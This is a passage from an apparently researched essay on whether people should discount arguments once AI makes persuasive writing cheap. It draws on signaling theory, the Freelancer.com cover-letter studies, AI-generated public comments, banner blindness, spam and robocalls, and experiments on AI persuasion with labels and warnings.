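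Spot checks work better than this suggests. If five of the 25 claims are false and she looks up five at random, she has about a 71 percent chance of catching at least one. But they won't expose an argument made of 25 true claims that leaves out inconvenient facts. Checking therefore weakens the case for discounting every argument when the argument is a proof, is short, or might contain outright lies. It helps much less against selective evidence.

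Knowing the speaker further limits how much distrust is rational, because a public that was right to discount all arguments could still be right to heed expert warnings. A toxicologist who warns a town about its water gives residents an argument, but she also shows them that someone who has studied the matter is worried. An AI can produce an equally good argument for a false alarm, but that doesn't make her any more likely to raise one. If she sounds the alarm for 80 percent of real hazards and 20 percent of imaginary ones, her warning should raise a resident's probability that the hazard is real from 0.3 to 0.63, even if he ignores her reasoning.

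For this to work, the residents have to know that the warning comes from the toxicologist, and she needs a reason to be careful, such as having something to lose if she is wrong. She must also have judged the evidence well herself. If an AI talked her into the alarm, her warning is no more reliable than the AI's argument. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes public claims as resting on chains of testimony, inference and institutional certification, and outlines methods for auditing those chains. Such an audit could show whether she had tested the water or read a chatbot's summary.

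An AI system can build a track record as well. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects people to trust models less if the models start getting facts wrong. This loss of trust would correct errors that users notice, such as a wrong train time, sooner than errors they are unlikely to notice, such as one about the causes of kidney disease.

### An argument against arguments

The case for discounting arguments is itself an argument, so anyone who accepts it apparently has to discount it too. Conciliatory views about disagreement raise a similar puzzle. On these views, you should become less confident when someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with you. But people equally well placed to judge disagree about conciliatory views, so it seems that anyone who holds such a view should abandon it. Knoks (2021), in *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*,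 models such cases formally and finds that the conciliatory advice is reasonable even though it looks odd.

The objection doesn't justify ordinary trust in arguments either. Suppose the listener has doubts about the case for discounting and gives equal chances to the world of 80 and 20 percent and the world of 95 and 90. A convincing argument about the additive should bring her belief to about 0.41, well short of 0.63. She can also reach the crucial third step through experience. If she asks a chatbot for the best case on each side of an unfamiliar question and finds both convincing, she has seen the problem for herself, as Alexander did with his history books.

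The objection rules out only a policy with no exceptions. A listener who discounted every argument would also have to discount the one that led her to do so, and would have no reason left for the policy. If she discounts only the arguments she can't check, she can keep her reason, because she can check the arithmetic behind it with a calculator.

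## What happens when persuasive writing costs almost nothing?

A reader who can't check an argument may still learn something from the effort someone put into writing it. A resident who spends an evening on a letter about a dangerous junction probably cares about the junction, and an applicant whose cover letter shows they read the job advertisement carefully probably wants the job. AI can now produce either letter in seconds. Economists have models of how effort conveys information, and online hiring gives them unusually good data on what happens when writing no longer takes effort.

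### Why effort was informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can tell able applicants from weak ones when anyone can claim to be able. He answered that some acts are costly signals, which are informative because they are easier for people who have the quality in question.

Suppose a job applicant gains 10 points if the employer believes she is able. The time and effort of writing a careful application takes away 4 points for an able applicant and 12 for a weak one, who has to look up what the able one already knows. An able applicant would gain 6 points overall by writing one and a weak applicant would lose 2, so only able applicants write them. The employer can therefore trust that the sender of a careful application is able without knowing anything else about them.

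Now suppose AI cuts the cost to 0.5 for both able and weak applicants. Everyone sends a careful application, so the likelihood ratio is 1 again and the employer learns nothing from it. If one applicant in four is able, the employer is only 25 percent confident that any given applicant is. If the benefit to applicants shrinks in proportion to that confidence, to 2.5, each ends up with 2 after the cost. That is 4 less than able applicants had before and 2 more than weak ones had.

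The signal fails because good writing no longer costs weak writers more than able ones. If AI had cut the able writer's cost to 0.5 and left the weak writer's at 12, the signal would have worked as well as before, with less wasted effort. Even able applicants can be better off without the signal. In this example, they would be better off with everyone using AI if more than 65 percent of applicants were able, because the employer would think well enough of the average applicant. Spence found the same possibility in his own model.

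A careful application that anyone can send is cheap talk, a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the reader can't check at once. Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the reader and has somewhat different interests. In the model, she can credibly reveal only a range that contains the truth, and she can tell the reader more when their interests are closer.

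For example, suppose a safety inspector knows how dangerous a chemical is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and wants the public to react as if it were 10 points worse than it is. If people took her exact figures at face value, she would add 10, and once they expected that, they could no longer rely on the figures. She can credibly tell them only whether the danger is above or below 30. They then react as if it were 65 or 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true figure is 30, she wants a reaction of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she does best by telling the truth on either side of 30. If she wanted people to overreact by 25 points or more, they would have no reason to believe anything she said.

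A doctor whose patient trusts her motives loses no credibility when chatbots learn to write like doctors, provided the patient knows who is speaking. Her words were already free, so cheaper writing doesn't change why the patient believes her. Horton, Johari and Kircher, in *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, tested free messages in an online labor market. They asked employers about their preferences and showed only some of the answers to job-seekers. Job-seekers who saw the answers applied to more suitable employers and adjusted the pay they asked for, and the matches improved. Presumably the employers had little to gain from lying about what they wanted.

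When readers can't recognize quality, the people who supply it may leave. Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes this problem in the used car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad. The same can happen in hiring. Suppose an able worker is worth 10 to an employer and won't work for less than 6, while a weak worker is worth 2 and would accept 1. If one worker in four is able, the average worker is worth 4. An employer who can't tell them apart offers at most 4, so the able workers leave, and the most he will then offer is 2. In public debate, a researcher could likewise stop writing careful reports because readers give them no more credit than a chatbot's. Readers would then be right to discount everything, although their discounting had caused her to stop.

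### What happened on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is a website where people hire freelancers for small jobs. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, it introduced a tool that writes an application with one click. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed about 61,000 postings for coding jobs and the 2.7 million applications they received between January 2021 and July 2024.

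A language model measured tailoring by grading applications on nine criteria. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. An application that nearly duplicated another by the same worker scored zero on those five. The other four included relevant experience and clear English. The total ran from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on an application improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting her bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to value the score, because the same worker scored higher on applications she spent longer on, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only a minute and a half, so even very little effort can be informative.

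Afterwards the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and applications from the site's own tool averaged 11.9. By the spring and summer of 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15 to employers. A higher score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among applications from the tool, those that took longer scored lower. These findings are observational, and other things changed over the same years, including the average number of applications per posting, which rose from 29 to 63.

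The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model like Spence's to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the written application. In the simulated market, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tend to charge more, and they can no longer show employers that they are more able. Average wages fall by 5 percent, which roughly compensates employers for the weaker workers they get.

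The 19 percent drop is an estimate of what would happen if applications became useless as signals and nothing else changed, though Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, describes it as something that happened on the site. In the real market, employers were still paying $15 for a better application. The model also infers ability from workers' bids and the time they spent applying, rather than using a direct measure. The actual average winning bid fell by about 5 percent, from $113 to $108, but that drop also reflects everything else that changed in the market.

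Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the tool, using 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with the employer) weakened by 52 percent, and its link with job offers disappeared. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs and reviews, and the score's link with callbacks grew by 22 percent. Employers hired as often as before, and wages didn't change, which is some evidence against the simulated fall in wages, at least in the first few months.

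Employers also trusted honest writers' letters less. They couldn't see who had used the tool, and the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70 percent for letters written with it and by 36 percent for letters written without it. Some letters in the second group probably came from ChatGPT, so the link may have weakened less for letters that people wrote entirely by themselves. Even so, this is evidence that distrust spreads to honest messages, as it must for generalized distrust to develop. But these employers distrusted only the letters, and they came to rely more on reviews.

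Employers may still notice when a worker puts effort into a letter. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44 percent. The editing may not have caused this increase, because she may have spent longer on letters for jobs that suited her.

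Recruiters have more to judge in applications for permanent jobs. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students in the Netherlands write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know ChatGPT was involved, rated that group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants gained most, so the letters revealed less about applicants' ability. Yet the students with ChatGPT were no more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT improved standard passages such as the introduction, but not the applicant's motivation or the clarity of the letter, which recruiters cared about more. The students used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so AI could well be better at expressing motivation now.

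### Twenty thousand letters about clean air

Letters to a regulator work as a signal in much the same way, except that they show how many people care and how much. The air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 messages opposing proposed clean air rules, and its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. According to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), opponents had used CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and the messages carried some weight with the agency.

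The agency's staff wrote to about 175 of the senders to ask whether the messages were theirs. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. Even if those five were typical, the true share of unauthorized messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Planning Magazine reports that the agency did not definitively conclude that AI had written the comments. CiviClick's chief executive told a trade publication, as quoted in Government Technology, that the company had contacted more than half a million people to get that many messages. So the messages could represent thousands of worried residents or very few, and the board had no good way to find out. If it ignores the volume of mail next time, the two people who confirmed their messages will lose influence too.

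In a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, campaigners quoted in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign That Used Residents' Identities* (2026) say that residents discovered emails in their names that they had never written or authorized. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that twenty-two state and local officials have asked California's attorney general to investigate both campaigns.

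People faked public support before chatbots existed. In 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than a million comments from invented constituents asking it to repeal net neutrality rules. The Brennan Center points out that regulators discovered this only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so alike. A language model can easily word each comment differently.

Mass AI persuasion mostly makes the number of comments a less reliable measure of support. A comment that contains a new pollution measurement is still useful, because staff can check the measurement no matter who sent it.

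### What could replace the signal

A replacement signal has to meet Spence's condition: it must be harder for dishonest or careless senders to produce than for honest and careful ones. A track record meets it because good reviews are hard to get without doing good work. Spence left reputation out of his model because job applicants enter the market too rarely to build one. Freelancers apply for work constantly, so employers on Freelancer.com could check their track records.

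But newcomers have no record. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after the release of ChatGPT, 84 percent of applicants had never been hired on the site. Records may also reveal little about ability, since reputation and other visible traits explained only about 3 percent of the variation in the model's estimates of it. A scientist giving her first public warning is in the same position as a new freelancer, however good her evidence.

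Readers might also fall back on what Spence calls indices, traits such as race and sex that a person can't choose. Employers on Freelancer.com can see an applicant's country and could use it as a crude substitute for the letter. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, however, hiring shifts much less between visible groups than between levels of ability, which is somewhat reassuring.

The air regulator is considering requiring senders to prove they are human. Requiring them to prove their identity as well would stop companies from sending comments under other people's names. The regulator still wouldn't know how much each person cared, since someone can approve an AI-written letter with one click. An identity requirement would also exclude people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a refinery worker reporting a leak. The regulator would have to check identities before people send their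 comments, because about 170 of the 175 senders it contacted afterwards never answered.

A personal recommendation vouches for both an applicant's identity and her quality. Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead* (2026) gives the example of a university applicant whom a former student recommends. The former student risks some of her own reputation, which gives her a reason to be careful. Applicants who don't know an insider get no such help, even if they are better qualified.

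Content provenance, a record of how someone made a message, would separate human writing from AI writing directly. In another experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, recruiters could identify letters written with ChatGPT no better than chance. When the researchers told some of the 401 recruiters which letters these were, those recruiters rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. Ratings of the weaker letters didn't differ systematically. A reliable label could therefore restore part of the signal for people who write very well unaided. It would be little help to an able engineer with poor English, who may need AI to explain herself clearly. Reliable labels are also hard to produce outside an experiment, since anyone can retype a chatbot's text.

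Once some people can prove their quality, the others may come under suspicion. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle, roughly the inverse of Akerlof's principle. If proof costs nothing, the sellers with the best goods provide it. The next best follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until buyers assume the worst about anyone who offers no proof. This works well when everyone can provide proof. But if readers came to expect verified human authors, they might dismiss the anonymous refinery worker as a bot.

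Senders could also put money at stake. Suppose the applicants whose letters now cost 0.5 each must also leave a deposit of 12, which they lose if their work turns out badly. If 10 percent of able workers and 90 percent of weak ones lose the deposit, applying costs an able worker 1.7 on average and a weak one 11.3. Being believed is still worth 10, so only able workers apply, as they did before AI. The scheme needs someone who can judge the work fairly, and it shuts out able people who can't afford the deposit.

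A fee that senders never get back is less precise. In the theory Kartik (2005) develops in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, senders can convey more if they also visibly throw money away. A $5 charge for commenting on a regulation might work like this, because people who don't care wouldn't pay it. But the charge would matter far more to a pensioner than to a gas company, so the regulator would partly be measuring wealth. Rationing avoids this if nobody can buy a larger ration. Freelancer.com gives its free members six applications a month, so using one shows real interest, but it also sells an allowance of 100 for $8.95.

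An expert who warns the public under her own name, like the toxicologist who warned about the town's water, risks her reputation instead of money. That risk deters careless warnings only if people eventually find out whether she was right. An established professor has more reputation to lose than a graduate student, so readers have more reason to believe the professor even when both have seen the same data.

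### Where hiring is a poor model

Careful writing was always a better sign of diligence than of truth. A programmer whose application shows a close reading of the job post will probably also read the client's instructions closely. But a crank may spend ten years on a theory of ancient history and still be wrong. Readers of public arguments therefore lose less information than employers do when writing stops requiring effort.

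Job applicants and health agencies also have different interests. Almost every applicant wants the job, whether or not they are suited to it, whereas a health agency mostly wants what its readers want. Galdin and Silbert draw a similar distinction between people who write to persuade and people who write to inform. AI can make the first group's writing a less reliable signal, but it can help the second group write more clearly. An agency that used it to explain a water warning in plain language might lose no credibility.

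Some public claims are also far easier to check than a stranger's ability. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one extreme in the theory of communication. At the other, senders can withhold information but can't lie about it. A contamination reading that any laboratory can repeat is close to this second extreme, unlike an applicant's promise to work hard, which is close to cheap talk. The reading loses little credibility when AI makes persuasive writing easy to produce.

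In other respects, public argument is more fragile than hiring. An employer finds out within days or weeks whether the website works, and in Spence's model this feedback keeps employers' beliefs accurate. Someone who reads about a food additive may never learn who was right. On Freelancer.com, employers who had recently hired someone reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51 percent, while other employers reduced it by 29 percent. Most readers of public arguments get even less feedback than the employers who hadn't hired recently. They could keep trusting polished writing long after polish has stopped being a useful signal, or become too suspicious and never discover the mistake.

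Employers also have a strong reason to keep looking for someone they can trust, because they need the work done. A citizen can simply believe no one about the additive and go about her day. The steady hiring rate on Freelancer.com is therefore weak evidence that people who stop trusting written arguments will look for a more reliable source.

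## What did advertising, spam and robocalls teach people to ignore?

Most people already ignore banner ads, junk email and calls from unknown numbers, and a citizen who gives up on arguments from strangers would be doing the same. Those ads, emails and calls are the nearest precedents for mass AI persuasion, and they have gone on for decades, so they show how people behave once they are used to a constant stream of unwanted messages.

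### What people know about persuaders

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. Their model has a target, such as a shopper, and an agent, such as a salesman. Over the years, the shopper forms beliefs about what salesmen want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work and whether they are fair. She then uses this knowledge for her own purposes, which may be to resist the salesman or to find a decent jacket with his help.

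Suppose a salesman tells a customer that a jacket suits her. Once she recognizes this as a sales tactic, she has a reason to stop treating his remark as evidence that the jacket suits her, because he would have said it either way.

The shopper has to notice the tactic first. According to the lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that this depends on whether ulterior motives come easily to mind and how much attention the person can spare. A distracted shopper may therefore miss the tactic. This seems to count against Mercier's view that overloaded people become more stubborn, though a shopper who misses the tactic might still not buy the jacket.

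People can also be too suspicious. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) describes experiments by the marketing researcher Peter Darke and two colleagues with 102 people who bought sunglasses at a kiosk. Sales clerks flattered some buyers before the purchase, flattered others after it, and only chatted with the rest. Darke concluded that people assume the worst even when the clerk has no obvious motive, such as when the flattery comes too late to win the sale.

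People still view some advertising tactics favourably. Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson asked more than 400 consumers about 20 common advertising and sales tactics, and Public Citizen, an American consumer group, reports that 13 of the 20 drew favourable responses. Kellogg Insight (2017) presents this as a challenge to the marketing industry's belief that customers distrust all advertising. The answers show that people tell tactics apart, though approving of a tactic in a survey isn't the same as believing a claim in a real advertisement.

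Learning to spot one persuasion tactic may not help people spot the next. In *Winning the Battle but Losing the War*, Wilson, Darke and Sengupta (2021) trained consumers to spot endorsers who lacked relevant expertise. The training left them more vulnerable to a different trick in the same advertisement, a footnote that restricted the offer. If the same happens with AI persuasion, a public campaign about fake experts could make people less alert to selective evidence.

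### How far distrust of one advertisement spreads

The clearest evidence that distrust spills over from one advertisement to others comes from Darke and Ritchie (2007). They were interested in ordinary deceptions, such as a photo service that advertises a well-known brand of paper but prints on an inferior one. In a series of studies, they found that people who had encountered a deceptive advertisement responded less favourably to later ones, even when these came from other companies or regions, concerned other kinds of products or made other types of claims. The effect also hurt companies with superior products.

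Darke and Ritchie call the mechanism defensive stereotyping. The deception brings to mind negative beliefs about advertising and marketing in general, and people apply these beliefs to the next advertisement they see. Ray reports that the effect was still present 24 hours later. In *Great expectations and broken promises*, Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010) similarly found that when a product failed to live up to expectations, people came to distrust unrelated products and companies too.

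A consumer who becomes less trusting of honest and dishonest advertisers alike is more sceptical but no better at telling them apart, which harms the honest ones. But the distrust that Darke and Ritchie measured spread from one advertisement to another, and the stereotype was about marketing. A consumer who thinks worse of marketers has no particular reason to think worse of her doctor.

A day is also too short to show whether distrust lasts. Internet advertising alone brought in about $22.7 billion in 2009, according to figures in *Text Advertising Blindness*. If every deceptive advertisement permanently lowered trust in all the others, advertising should have become nearly worthless long before then. The distrust may fade, or advertisements may work on people who don't believe them, for instance by making a brand familiar.

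According to the stereotype account, how far distrust spreads after AI persuasion depends on what people blame. Suppose a woman discovers that the "local mother" who talked her out of a vaccine was an AI account. She might distrust AI text, strangers on that website, or anyone who posts about vaccines. Only the last would make her ignore a named paediatrician who posts about measles.

### Not seeing the banner

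Whether people trust a message matters less if they never look at it. Benway and Lane (1998), who coined the term "banner blindness", asked people to find particular facts on a website and put the quickest route to those facts in a large banner meant to be impossible to miss. Most people didn't use it. In a second experiment, 55 of 71 participants could not recognize the banners afterwards, although the banners had been relevant to their search.

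Later researchers tracked people's eyes. In *Text Advertising Blindness*, 25 people searched a website about travel in Hawaii for facts such as the altitude of a town. The researchers hid some of the answers in the main text and others in what looked like small text advertisements:

| Where the answer was | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Main text | 82% |
| Advertisements at the top of the page | 53% |
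| Advertisements at the right-hand side | 37% |

How people searched also depended on what they thought each area was. Of the 25 participants, 24 recognized the right-hand column as advertising, and they usually looked at it last. Only 12 recognized the advertisements at the top. The others tended to mistake them for related links, and they began their searches there. The participants were all students at one university, but the pattern agrees with other eye-tracking research. Nielsen (2007), in *Banner Blindness*, concluded from recordings of hundreds of pages that users almost never look at anything that resembles an advertisement, whether or not it is one.

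Looking like an advertisement only partly explains why people miss banners. In her thesis *Banner blindness*, Benway found that people also missed plain-text banners that looked nothing like advertisements. They missed banners more often when they were far from the other links on the page. When she gave one item in a list of search results a brightly coloured background, people chose it more often and more quickly. Norman (1999), in *Banner Blindness, Human Cognition and Web Design*, suggested that people look where they have learned to expect links. He stressed that the theory was untested, but Benway's results fit it well.

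If Norman is right, much of banner blindness involves no judgement about honesty. The effect also depends on the task. In an experiment by Pagendarm and Schaumburg (2001), people looking for specific facts remembered less about the banners than people who were browsing aimlessly. A resident looking up bus times could therefore miss a water warning at the top of the council's website even if she trusted the council completely.

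Ignoring banners still takes some effort, and people don't ignore all of them. Burke, Hornof and Nilsen found that people rarely looked directly at banners but searched more slowly when banners were present. Schmidt (2022) estimates that people are likely to avoid fewer than half (43 to 46 percent) of the banner ads embedded in mobile pages.

Advertisers can get around the habit of ignoring advertisements by disguising them. Nielsen found that people look at an advertisement more when it resembles the rest of the page, but he considered such disguises unethical because they can mislead people. Mass AI persuasion can go further, since a post by an AI account can look exactly like a post by a neighbour. People could not then tell by looking which posts to skip, so they would have to read the AI posts or skip their neighbours' posts too.

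### Calls from unknown numbers

People can't tell an honest phone call from a fraudulent one until they answer. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, 19 percent of adults said they generally answered their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Another 67 percent didn't answer but checked any voicemail, and 14 percent ignored the voicemail too. So most of those who didn't answer still tried to find out who had called, and voicemail let them do it with less effort.

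This caution also makes it harder for honest callers to reach people. The response rate to Pew's telephone polls fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 9 percent in 2012 and 6 percent in 2018. A pollster needed about three numbers for each interview in 1997 and about seventeen in 2018. Robocalls, automated calls that often play a recording, probably contributed to the fall. But most of it had happened by 2012, and caller ID, telemarketing and the move to mobile phones also affected how people used their phones over the same period.

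During the COVID-19 pandemic, health departments called infected people to ask whom they might have exposed, then called those contacts. Many officials complained that people ignored the calls because they were used to robocalls. Lash, Moonan and colleagues (2021) found that, in records from 14 American health authorities, two out of three infected people either could not be reached or named no contacts.

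The low yield of contact tracing is well documented, but the role of robocalls is mostly the officials' impression. Some people may have been too ill to talk, and some records probably had the wrong number. Robocalls also can't explain why others answered but named nobody, perhaps to spare their friends a quarantine. Still, the impression is plausible because few people answer calls from unknown numbers. Massachusetts acted on it by making its tracers' calls appear as "MA COVID Team". A health department could measure the label's effect by showing it on a random half of its calls and comparing answer rates.

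Even if the officials were right, the people who didn't answer the phone never heard what the tracers had to say, so they hadn't concluded that the tracers were lying.

### When senders use up each other's audience

Economists call this problem information congestion. Each sender uses some of the reader's attention without paying for it and leaves less for other senders, much as each driver in a traffic jam slows down the rest.

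Suppose that opening a message takes a reader 1 unit of time and effort, and that a useful message is worth 10 units to her. Opening messages at random is then worthwhile only if more than 10 percent of them are useful. If she gets 100 messages a week and 20 are useful, she opens them all and ends the week 100 units ahead. Then sending messages becomes cheaper, and 1,900 useless ones arrive each week as well. Only 1 percent are now useful, so opening a message brings her 0.1 units on average but still takes 1, and she stops opening them.

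The 20 useful messages are as good as before, but nobody reads them. The 1,900 others could all be accurate notices about things she doesn't need. Congestion therefore differs from the earlier calculation about whether listening is worthwhile, in which false messages did the harm.

If one message in a thousand contained a warning about contaminated water, and she valued that warning at 5,000, opening every message would be worthwhile again. But she would have to know that some of the messages were warnings like this. Once she stops opening them, she stops learning what they contain, so she could go on ignoring them long after the share of useful messages had recovered.

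Senders create this much congestion because a message can be nearly worthless and still be profitable to send. Kanich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and measured the results of its spam. Almost 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth under $3,000 in total. A charge of a hundredth of a cent per email would have cost the spammer about $35,000, while a dentist emailing appointment reminders to 500 patients would have paid five cents.

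Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, shows that a higher cost of sending can leave even senders better off. Senders know what is in their messages, so a charge makes them do some of the sorting that readers would otherwise do. In Anderson and de Palma's *Information Congestion* (2009), readers examine more messages when the average message is better, and a higher cost of sending can improve that average. Anderson and de Palma also find that letting people opt out, as do-not-call lists do, works better than banning the calls, but that too many people opt out because they don't consider what useful callers lose.

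AI could worsen or ease congestion. It makes personal messages cheaper to produce, which increases their number. It could also match messages to readers more closely, so more of them would be useful. But a sender can use the same skill to make a useless message look useful until the reader has opened it.

### Why email survived

Email survived years in which most of it was spam because software now does most of the sorting. Without that sorting, these calculations imply that people would have stopped using email. Suppose the reader with 2,000 messages gets a filter that lets through 90 percent of the useful ones and 2 percent of the rest. She sees 18 useful messages and about 40 useless ones, so 31 percent are useful. Opening them all leaves her about 122 ahead, which is more than she gained before the flood.

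*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a simple filter of this kind. The program counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their other mail. A word that appears in 4 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of other mail is 40 times as common in spam, so it counts heavily against a message. That 40 is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule again, but software can calculate it without tiring as a person would. The program combines the evidence from the words that best distinguish spam from other mail into one probability, and removes the message if the probability is high enough. Modern filters also examine who sent the message, whether the sender's address is genuine and how other recipients reacted.

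An AI assistant could do something similar for persuasion, and unlike early filters, it can read. If it cut the effort of examining a message from 1 to 0.05, going through all 2,000 would take 100 and bring in 200. The reader would be 100 ahead, as she was before the flood, without missing anything the assistant recognized as useful. An assistant can also look for many tactics at once, whereas the consumers Wilson and colleagues trained got better at spotting one tactic and worse at spotting another.

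Spam is easier to filter than misleading arguments, however, because people usually recognize it, and each report gives the filter another example to learn from. Someone persuaded by a misleading argument won't report it, because she thinks it was a good one. She may even report the rebuttal. An assistant that learned from her reports would therefore learn her opinions along with her standards of honesty.

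Evidence about the sender would be more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to judge the argument. An assistant could point out that 400 accounts posting about a dam were all created in the same week, and leave the user to weigh what they wrote. Persuaders would respond by using older accounts or paying real people to post. That would make persuasion more expensive, which would help somewhat because spam depends on being almost free to send.

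Filters also make mistakes. In the example, the filter removes 2 of the 20 useful messages. If it is based on what was useful in the past, it will probably lose the unusual ones, such as the first warning about an unfamiliar chemical, from a scientist the user has never heard of. The user won't see what she has missed unless she looks in the spam folder. She also has to trust the company that runs the filter.

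### Avoiding the channel, keeping the argument

Advertising, spam and robocalls mostly taught people where not to look. People skip the right-hand column of a web page but read the same kind of text if they think it is part of the article. They let an unknown number ring and then check the voicemail. Habits like these do honest senders a lot of harm, but people who have them can still be persuaded by a good argument from a friend or a newspaper.

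The research on banners and telephone calls measured whether people looked or answered, so it can't show whether arguments lost force once people had read or heard them. The main exception is Darke and Ritchie's studies, in which people saw the later advertisements and thought less of them. Even in those studies, the distrust applied to a category that people could easily recognize.

AI persuasion differs in ways that could weaken the comparison. Unlike banner ads, which appear unrequested, chatbots answer questions people chose to ask, so people have no habit of skipping the answers. And where AI accounts pass for ordinary people, readers can't avoid them without avoiding ordinary people too. Robocalls are a closer comparison for these accounts than banner ads are, because they made honest callers lose much of their audience too.

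A health department in that position can still reach people in other ways, such as leaving a voicemail, asking doctors to tell their patients about the water, or sending a letter home with schoolchildren. Each of these works only while people expect something useful from it, so the department would have reason to worry if AI persuasion filled these channels too.

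## Are people discounting arguments made by AI?

Participants in AI persuasion experiments have already agreed to listen, so these experiments can test whether people discount the arguments they hear, which the research on banners and phone calls cannot. If people had learned to discount what AI tells them, AI should persuade them poorly, or at least less well when they know they are talking to an AI.

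### How far a chatbot moves people

In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a person, and then rate their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement beyond the comparison group, in points |
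|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters, before coaching | 8.3 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public | 4.7 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from an outside firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

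The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims.

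These listeners gave a lot of weight to a long list of claims they couldn't check, which they wouldn't have done if they were discounting such claims. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That isn't a sign of discounting, because the human persuaders' influence had also faded, to the point where the researchers could no longer detect it.

Hackenburg and colleagues see only weak evidence that people limit AI persuasion by dismissing arguments because an AI made them. Their own experiments are a poor test of this because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI.

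### Labels and warnings

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Almost 95 percent of the readers given the AI label believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label did not significantly change that effect or how accurate readers thought the message was.

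The experiment rules out a large discount but not a small one. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the message's effect by up to 1.7 points, a little under a fifth of the total. Compared with the human label, the reduction could have been as much as 2.9 points. Among readers who believed the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human labels was 1.8 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Older readers reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. The test also gave AI some advantages, since the label called the model an expert and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views.

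Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that covers motives as well as the information in a label, which only identifies the writer. Before talking to an AI that would argue against their political views, some participants read that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short text reduced attitude change by 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect.

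The warning removed about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The 48 percent figure is an average over topics on which unwarned people moved by very different amounts. Still, this is better evidence that warnings can limit persuasion than anything in the label experiment, and it fits research on persuasion knowledge showing that people resist once they recognize an attempt to persuade them. It isn't certain that the mention of motives made the difference, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways. For example, one used written messages in 2024 and the other used live conversations with newer models.

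The warning had little effect on people's trust in generative AI in general. That trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from no change, and the data make a fall of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. People can therefore become warier of one conversation while trusting the technology about as much as before.

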